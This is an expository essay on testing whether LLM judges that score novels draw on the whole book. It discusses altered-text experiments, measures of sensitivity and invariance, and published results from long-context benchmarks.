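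Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the internal workings of two small judges, Themis and Prometheus. They inserted errors such as wrong names, numbers and verb tenses into short news summaries. They then ran each judge on the damaged summary while copying in internal values from its run on the clean one, a few at a time, to see which values restored the original rating. Early layers registered the error at the altered word, middle layers carried that information to the end of the input, and the rating formed around layer 25 or 26 of 32. Swapped names lowered the rating more than wrong tenses, as they should. Because the researchers kept only summaries whose rating had changed, their results show how errors affect the rating but not how often they do.

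The subtraction method could work for novels too. A tester would predict readers' ratings from length, genre, the author's earlier ratings and a few pages of prose, subtract the prediction from the actual ratings, and check whether the judge's scores still correlate with the remainder. If they did, the judge would be using something beyond those cues. That information could come from anywhere in the book, and the tester would have to alter the text to locate it.

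### Designing an altered-text test

A tester needs harmless edits as well as damaging ones. Harmless edits expose a judge that reacts to any change, and damaging edits expose one that never reacts. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

invariance = harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same / all harmless edits

sensitivity = damaging edits after which the verdict changes / all damaging edits

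Researchers tested seven judges on whether short scientific claims went beyond the evidence. They used harmless edits, which changed only the wording or format, and damaging ones, such as extending a claim about one river basin to all basins or deleting the word "may". When they set the judges' thresholds so that invariance to harmless edits was at least 90%, average invariance was 94.5% but average sensitivity to damaging edits was only 31.9%, so measuring invariance alone would have made the judges look much better than they were.

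With a novel, the damage can be much larger. If a tester deletes chapters 11 to 20 of Ruth's novel, a sound judge should mark the plot down heavily and leave the prose score about the same. But a drop could have other causes. The novel is now a third shorter, so a judge that rewards length would mark it down even without detecting that part of the story is gone. The chapter headings also reveal the cut by jumping from 10 to 21. And the cut removes a plot hole by taking out the reading of the will in chapter 20. The tester should start from a version without the plot hole, renumber the chapters after the cut, and compare the result with an abridgement of the same length that keeps the story intact.

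Shuffling a book's chapters preserves its length and wording. If the first and last three chapters stay in place, the scores of a judge that relies on the opening and ending will not change, while a sound judge should lower its scores for plot and pace. The main confound is that some novels are written to be read out of order. *Fractal Illusions* (2025) describes one that comes as separately bound chapters in a box, which readers can take in any order apart from the first and last. A judge might mistake a shuffled mystery for a similar experiment, so the test needs books with plainly chronological plots. It also has to ask for a score rather than the order of events, because Pink and colleagues found that models could recall the order of passages about as well in a shuffled novel as in the original.

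Another option is to replace several chapters with chapters of the same length from another book. Any attentive reader would notice, and a sound judge should lower the plot score wherever in the book the replacements appear. Failing this test would be strong evidence that a judge doesn't use the whole book, but passing it proves little, because a judge could spot the replacements from unfamiliar names on a single page without following the plot. Renaming the characters or taking the chapters from another book by the same author makes the test harder.

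The most precise test inserts a contradiction at a chosen depth. Suppose a cousin dies in chapter 2 of Ruth's novel, and the tester adds a phone call from him in chapter 8, 15 or 25. A sound judge should lower the plot score a little, and by about the same amount each time if readers mind the contradiction equally in all three places. A later call is also further from the death, so the tester should move both scenes together, keeping the distance between them fixed. A newly written scene may also stand out by its style, which is why Ahuja and colleagues made models identify the contradicted sentences in their plot-hole test.

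A single contradiction may also be too small to register. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio et al., 2026) asked seven models to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar in meaning two copies of an encyclopedia passage were when one sentence differed. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 took off up to 5 or 6 points more when the altered sentence was in the first half. For the other five models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, position changed the score by about a point or less. Even in the longest passages, which had only 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the copies as nearly identical when the middle sentence differed. A novel has thousands of sentences, and a judge has to notice the problem without a clean copy for comparison.

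Aksoy and colleagues also found that almost every model penalised an altered sentence less when the sentences around it came from an unrelated document. A likely reason is that unrelated text contains nothing for the altered sentence to contradict. Padding a story with unrelated text to vary its length may therefore make a contradiction seem less serious as well as harder to find.

### What existing tests have found

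The published test closest to a chapter swap is in *LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote research papers from outlines of real papers, which average about 4,750 words. The researchers replaced a growing share of the sections with sections from other generated texts, and the same model scored the results.

| Sections replaced | Fit to the outline | Coherence | Lack of repetition |
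|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 84 | 72 |
| 10% | 85 | 82 | 74 |
| 20% | 80 | 78 | 73 |
| 30% | 75 | 65 | 71 |
| 50% | 69 | 57 | 79 |
| 70% | 62 | 54 | 75 |
| 90% | 52 | 50 | 70 |

For the score that fell from 88 to 52, the judge received one section at a time, together with its outline. A section from another paper doesn't fit the outline, and a judge can detect this without any of the other sections. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a judge detects damage to a long text.

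The coherence prompt takes a whole document, so the fall from 84 to 50 under heavy damage is more relevant. Replacing a tenth of the sections lowered the score by only 2 points, which may be noise because the paper reports no repeated runs. In Ruth's novel, replacing a tenth would mean swapping three chapters for chapters from other books. The repetition score, which sections from other texts needn't affect much, showed no steady trend. That suggests the judge wasn't simply marking everything down. But these texts are only a twentieth the length of a novel.

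In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran a better-controlled test on 133 published papers. They made 391 damaged versions, for example by turning a correlation into a cause, adding a result that no experiment supported, or weakening a figure that a conclusion relied on. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Human annotators agreed that about 90% of a sample of the damaging edits made the paper less sound.

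None of the 12 automatic reviewers the researchers tested responded significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones, whether in score, tone or attention to soundness. To check that the test was sensitive enough to detect such a difference, they simulated a reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score, and the test detected the difference easily.

A review of the original paper and a review of a harmlessly edited copy had only 27% to 57% of their combined points in common, and that much variation makes a small real effect hard to see. The reviewers also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and the damaged papers had only two or three harmful edits each. The result is therefore little evidence of how a current judge would respond to ten missing chapters, but it shows that a fluent review with a reasonable score can hardly depend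 on whether the paper's argument holds.

FLAWS asks models to find errors in a paper instead of scoring it. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermine the main claims of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, which produced 713 damaged papers. Five models could then each return up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its ten passages 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2% of the time. The errors were unusually hard to find because the researchers discarded any that the model that inserted them could find again. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 inserted survived the filters.

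Xi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. Asking for an overall score is more like asking for a general review, so a judge that only scores a text would probably notice fewer errors than one asked to look for them.

Judging is easier when the damaged text appears beside the original. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged short answers by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, or padding them with repeated sentences. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. It chose the padded answer in only 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones, so its bias toward length was weak when the extra text was plain repetition. These figures are rough because there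 were only ten original answers per language. Even the judge's correct choices weren't very stable, since it reached the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 63% of the English pairs.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used the same model to judge one answer at a time. They had another model write two answers to each medical conversation, one that met a criterion written by a clinician and one that broke it. The judge passed the first answer and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

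The researchers also trained a program to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. The judge apparently tends to pass some criteria regardless of the answer. Similarly, a judge of books might have a usual score for "plot" or "characters" and adjust it only slightly for each book. The study tested only one small judge from 2024, and some of the answer pairs may not have been true opposites, so the exact rates don't transfer to current models.

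No published study appears to have damaged full-length novels and measured what happened to their overall scores.

### How to read the results: an invented example

Suppose a tester starts with the repaired version of Ruth's novel, in which the solicitor explains the duplicate will. The tester makes three damaged versions, replacing four chapters in each with chapters of the same length from another mystery and renaming the characters to match. The replaced chapters are 2 to 5 in the first version, 14 to 17 in the second, and 26 to 29 in the third. In a control version, the tester lightly rewords chapters 14 to 17 without changing the story.

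All five files should have identical formatting. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on student essays and found the judges least reliable when only the spacing or indentation had changed. The judge scores each version ten times, each time in a new conversation, with the versions in mixed order. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) warns that a model service can drift over time even at the setting meant to suppress randomness. If the tester ran all the intact copies on Monday and all the damaged ones on Friday, drift could look like an effect of the damage.

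The plot scores below are out of 100. Different groups of readers also rate each version, on the same scale.

| Version | Judge's mean score | Change from intact | Change in readers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | – | – |
| Middle reworded | 77 | −1 | 0 |
| Start damaged | 62 | −16 | −20 |
| Middle damaged | 74 | −4 | −17 |
| End damaged | 59 | −19 | −22 |

Suppose that the judge's scores for the same version have a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run. Two single runs on identical text would then differ by 4 points or more about a third of the time, so one run per version could not tell the damaged middle from noise. With ten runs per version, the margin of error on a difference between two means is about

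2.1 × 3 × √(2/10) ≈ 2.8 points

The 1-point drop for the reworded version is within that margin. The 4-point drop for the damaged middle is outside it, so the middle has some effect on the judge's score. But part of that drop could be a reaction to any change at all, and the damaged version scored only 3 points below the reworded one, barely more than the margin.

Damaging the start lowered the judge's score by 12 points more than damaging the middle, far more than noise could explain. But a confusing opening may really do more harm to a novel, so the judge's drops should be compared with the drops in readers' ratings. That comparison shows that this judge seriously underweights the middle. Its drop was 80% of the readers' drop for the start and 86% for the end, but only 24% for the middle.

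If all the damaged versions had scored about 78, the judge would probably be relying on something they share, such as the general quality of their prose. If the judge had criticized strange chapters in the middle in its written review but barely changed the plot score, it would have detected the damage without giving it much weight. A large drop for every version would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a foreign chapter is easier to notice than an abandoned subplot, even with the names changed.

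Ten runs on one novel measure only how much the judge varies on that novel. The effect of a damaged middle will also differ from book to book, and more runs on the same novel can't reduce that uncertainty. If the effect had a standard deviation of 8 points across books, thirty novels would give the average to within about 3 points. The result would also hold only for the judge tested. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching to another model can change how the judge ranks texts as well as how high it scores them overall, so adding or subtracting a constant won't convert old scores into new ones.

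Testing thirty novels in five versions, with ten runs per version, would take 1,500 runs and cost about $2,000 at GPT-6 Astra's listed input price. Using ten human readers per version would cost far more. Someone who has read one version of a mystery can't read another as a first-time reader, so each version needs its own readers, and 1,500 readings of six hours each would take 9,000 hours.

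## Whether failures at checking claims carry over to scores

Without a published test that damages whole novels and rescores them, doubts about one-pass judging rest on indirect evidence, mostly from tests in which models answer questions about a text. The argument from those tests to scores has four steps:

1. A sound overall score depends on features spread across the book, such as whether the plot is consistent.
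2. A judge that can't verify such a feature when asked about it doesn't register the feature when scoring.
3. LLM judges often can't verify these features.
4. So their scores don't reflect the whole book.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three need qualifying.

### Whether a sample of chapters is enough

Some qualities of a book, such as its prose, vary little between chapters, so a sample may be enough to judge them. If the quality of the prose in a thirty-chapter book varies between chapters with a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, the average of six randomly chosen chapters would typically differ from the average of all thirty by about 0.4 points. A judge that used a fifth of the book would therefore score its prose nearly as well as one that used it all.

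A judge may need even less than that. *SAGE* had a model score 100 short stories both from their text and from what it knew about each title and its reputation, and the two sets of scores were nearly identical. Half of the stories were canonical, and the model probably recognised many of them from the text, so it could have relied on reputation both times.

Sampling fails for qualities that depend on how chapters relate to one another. A random six of the thirty chapters would include both the burning and the reading of the will only 3.4% of the time. Even a judge that had both scenes would need the other chapters to be sure that nothing explains the contradiction. The payoff of a twist depends on how earlier chapters prepared for it. Pacing also depends on the surrounding chapters, since a quiet chapter may be a welcome rest after a chase but dull after three other slow chapters.

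How much it matters if a judge uses only part of a book depends on what the score is for. Judges given summaries agreed with readers' ratings about as well as judges given every chapter, so a judge may not need the full text to rank books by popularity. But a writer who wants to know whether the plot holds together needs a judge that takes the whole book into account.

### How people judge books they have half forgotten

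People forget most of the details of a novel and still have opinions about it that others take seriously. Psychologists distinguish memory for the gist of a text, its core meaning, from memory for its wording. *Hungarian Structural Focus* cites many studies in which people remembered the gist of sentences longer than their exact form. In *Video, text, and memory*, readers remembered exact wording less well after a day than immediately after reading, and even less well after a week.

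People also forget details faster than main events. In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* (Sacripante, Logie and colleagues, 2022), 232 people listened to two very short stories and retold them immediately and up to a month later. In one story, a father and son crash a bicycle after its brakes fail. The researchers counted the crash as gist and the boy sitting on the handlebars as a peripheral detail. People remembered more of the gist, and they lost the details faster over the month.

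People who rely on gist can also accept false statements. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* describes fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store wording and gist separately, and that when they rely on gist they may accept a sentence that fits the meaning but never appeared in the text. Models made a similar mistake on NoCha when they accepted both versions of an event. A person who read Ruth's novel a year ago might fail the same test and still be right that the plot is careless.

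That reader probably noticed the problem on reaching chapter 20, while the burning of the will was still fresh in memory. The annoyance could have outlasted the memory of its cause. If so, a wrong answer a year later is weak evidence of the reader's verdict, which formed much earlier. This account is plausible, but the experiments measured memory rather than judgments of quality, and Sacripante and colleagues used stories of only 59 and 73 words.

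### Whether models form anything like a gist

The full text of the book is still in a model's input when it answers, so having read the book long ago can't explain a wrong answer. But the model might register problems as it processes the text, as a reader does. When it processes chapter 20, its attention can draw on chapter 3, so it could in principle represent a conflict between the two chapters before anyone asks about the plot.

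Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found a simple version of this when they asked models to count short records scattered through long passages. The models' internal values at the end of each record carried a rough count of the records so far. A similar pattern remained when the researchers removed the instructions at the start of the prompt, so the models were keeping a tally before they were asked to count.

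The tally was noisy. A classifier could identify the running count, from 1 to 10, from these values only 46% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Gemma-4-E4B. When models had to give the total without writing out any reasoning, their median accuracy in 1,000-token passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. These models formed a running estimate that was good enough for a few records but not for many. It is unknown whether a large model forms a similar estimate of how coherent a plot is.

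*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a computational model of human memory that stores a story as its gist plus any surprising details. When it retells a story, it adds plausible details that it invents, such as a girl's favourite part of an aquarium being the shark tank. Software can therefore have gist memory, but the researchers built this system to have it, so it is not evidence that an ordinary LLM judge does.

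### Whether a wrong answer means missed evidence

A model can locate the evidence it needs and still answer wrongly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested small, older models, including Llama 3 8B, on answering questions from 30 documents and looking up one code among 100 pairs. Classifiers trained on the models' internal values identified the relevant document or pair more often than the models gave the right answer. For the codes, the classifiers were almost perfect even when the model answered wrongly.

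This weakens the second step of the argument less than it might seem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where a passage is differs from using what it contains. A score is an output, just as an answer is, so a model that fails to use evidence in its answers may also fail to use it in its scores.

A true/false test can also hide partial knowledge when a model's threshold between answers is badly placed. *When Long Contexts Break Logic* found that this caused many wrong answers to logic problems, and that a simple correction raised accuracy in one test condition to between 83% and 93% on several kinds of problem. On NoCha, a model might similarly have assigned the true claim a higher probability than its false twin but labelled both true. A score out of 100 could reflect that slight difference.

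The best direct evidence that judges miss what they can't work out comes from short texts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human analysts in marking 1,200 answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. The table shows how closely four of the judges agreed with the analysts. Higher numbers mean closer agreement.

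| Judge | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly | Same incorrect questions, with a human-written answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges agreed with people far less on questions that the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. Giving the judges the human-written answer restored agreement, which suggests that the problem was missing knowledge rather than, say, unclear marking standards.

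In this experiment, though, one fact decided the whole verdict. A novel's score combines many qualities, and a judge that misses the problem with the will could still be right about the dialogue. If a judge fails to verify a feature, its score is less likely to reflect that feature, but it still might.

### Being told what to look for

The objections so far suggest that a judge may detect more than its answers show. It may also detect less when scoring, because a request for a score, unlike a claim, doesn't specify what to look for. If that guidance helps, checking claims is easier than scoring, and a judge that checks claims well may still miss the same problem when scoring.

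*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; not the *CLIPPER* team) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with more and less guidance. In one task, the model follows an eight-step program through 320 shuffled records of past computations, and the result of each step helps it find the next record. It got 94% of these completely right with all the records in its prompt. In another task, it receives 700 memos and must find the 15 that conflict with the rest. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another schedules her for Monday, and a third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for Friday. The model found the exact set only 44% of the time.

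The 44% result is better than it sounds, because a model that caught each contradiction 95% of the time, with no false alarms, would still find all 15 in only 46% of attempts. But the model also had two advantages that a judge rating a plot lacks, since the memos state plain facts and the model knew it was looking for contradictions.

A cleaner test would use one novel and one judge, with a new conversation for each request. The tester would ask about the will, then ask for any contradictions in the plot, then ask for a plot score with reasons. If the judge mentioned the will less often with each request, the drop would come from the requests giving less guidance.

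### Tallying evidence across a whole text

Some qualities of a novel depend on many small observations. To decide whether the middle drags, a judge has to consider how much happens in each chapter. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can add up evidence in this way.

Half of the test uses collections of short items, such as text messages or headlines, each with a date and a user number. A question might be how many messages are spam, or whether one topic became more common after a certain date. Each item is easy to classify, but the model has to classify nearly all of them and keep count.

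The other half is closer to fiction. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a fantasy story over many episodes. The questions are about things such as how many spells the characters cast, which fans had already counted by hand. An exact answer scores 1, and a number that is wrong by n scores 0.75ⁿ. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Short items, 8,000 tokens | Short items, 128,000 tokens | One episode, 55,000 tokens | Three episodes, 175,000 tokens |
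|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered nearly 80% of SagaScale's questions about whole novels, so a model can be good at finding facts in a book and much worse at tallying them. Supplying the correct label for every item to be tallied raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in the tallying. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a search tool than with the full text of one or two episodes.

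Some of the low scores come from missing answers rather than wrong ones. With 256,000 tokens of short items, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of room for its reasoning on 64% of questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%. An LLM judge nearly always returns a number, so a user might never learn that the task was too much for it.

Oolong's scoring is also stricter than judging a novel requires. If 46 scenes in a book are dull and a model counts 40, the model scores 18%, even though its view of the pacing would be about right. A low Oolong score shows that a model can't tally precisely, but the model may still have a usable impression of the whole book.

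Tallying is still much harder than finding for more recent models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on texts of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. As the texts got longer, its score stayed between 93% and 95% on RULER, which mostly tests retrieval, but fell from 72% to 48% on Oolong's short items. Each length had only 30 Oolong questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the decline is clear.

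Models do better with tools that let them work through the text in pieces. In Pham and colleagues' tests on Oolong's short items, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% reading the text directly and 70% to 86% with such tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5, from 59% with the full text to 72% as a coding agent. Sandlund trained a much smaller model to divide a text among copies of itself, none of which handled more than 8,000 tokens. On texts of 40,000 tokens or more, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 at some lengths and up to 9 points worse at others. Judging a book in chunks may therefore work better than judging it in one pass for qualities that require tallying.

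### How far newer models escape the argument

The claim that judges often can't verify features of a whole book was easier to defend in 2024, when the best model on NoCha missed more than two in five pairs. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol with the most effective tool found all the conflicting memos every time, at about half the cost of reading them directly.

But progress is uneven. Across Pham and colleagues' four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60% when it read the text directly, while the other four models each averaged 10% or less. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but scores dropped sharply on harder ones. Whether a judge can verify a feature therefore depends on the model, the length of the book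 and the kind of feature.

### Whether written reasoning supplies the missing search

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring could give itself the guidance that the request lacks. Shan and colleagues observed this in models counting records. Without written reasoning, the models spread their attention over all the records at once. With it, they listed the records one by one, focusing on the next record each time. Across the 12 groups of models, average accuracy was 28 to 63 percentage points higher with reasoning.

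Accuracy still fell as the text grew longer. With reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly every time in 1,000 tokens, but only 43% of the time in 20,000. If a model misses each record with probability γ, it finds all N of them with probability

(1 − γ)^N

A model with a 2% chance of missing each record would find all of 5 records 90% of the time, but all of 30 only 55% of the time. One missed detail is less likely to spoil a score than an exact count. The bigger difference is that the counting question specified what to list, while a model judging plot has to choose for itself. If it lists only memorable scenes from the opening and ending, its reasoning won't lead it back to chapter 20.

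Evidence from other tasks on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025; not the PRELUDE team) found that prompts could fix some failures by guiding the model through enough steps. On Oolong's short items, a higher reasoning setting stopped helping GPT-5 nano beyond 64,000 tokens. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), adding step-by-step reasoning to open models on 174 Oolong tasks raised accuracy from 28.7% to 31.0% in one comparison and lowered it from 43.1% to 36.2% in another.

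Telling the judge to think carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough. Having it list each chapter's events before it scores would probably help more, but only when the list includes the events that make up a problem.

A genuine quotation in the judge's reasoning shows that the model had access to that passage, but doesn't prove that it searched the whole book. Thirty 50-word quotations, one from each chapter, would cover only about 1.5% of Ruth's novel. Quotations also can't show that an author abandoned a subplot, because that depends on what the rest of the book leaves out.

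A quotation also doesn't show that the passage affected the score, since the judge may have produced the score first and found support for it afterwards. An altered-text test can check this. If repairing the quoted scene doesn't raise the score, the quoted problem probably had little effect on it.

### The version that survives

The four-step argument holds only in a narrower form, which applies to a given model, a given book length and a quality that a sample of the book can't reveal, such as consistency. If the model usually can't verify that quality even when the prompt says what to look for, its score for that quality probably doesn't depend on the relevant evidence. The score still might, because a vague impression of that evidence could influence it even if the impression couldn't support a correct answer. The argument doesn't show that LLM judges in general ignore most of a book.
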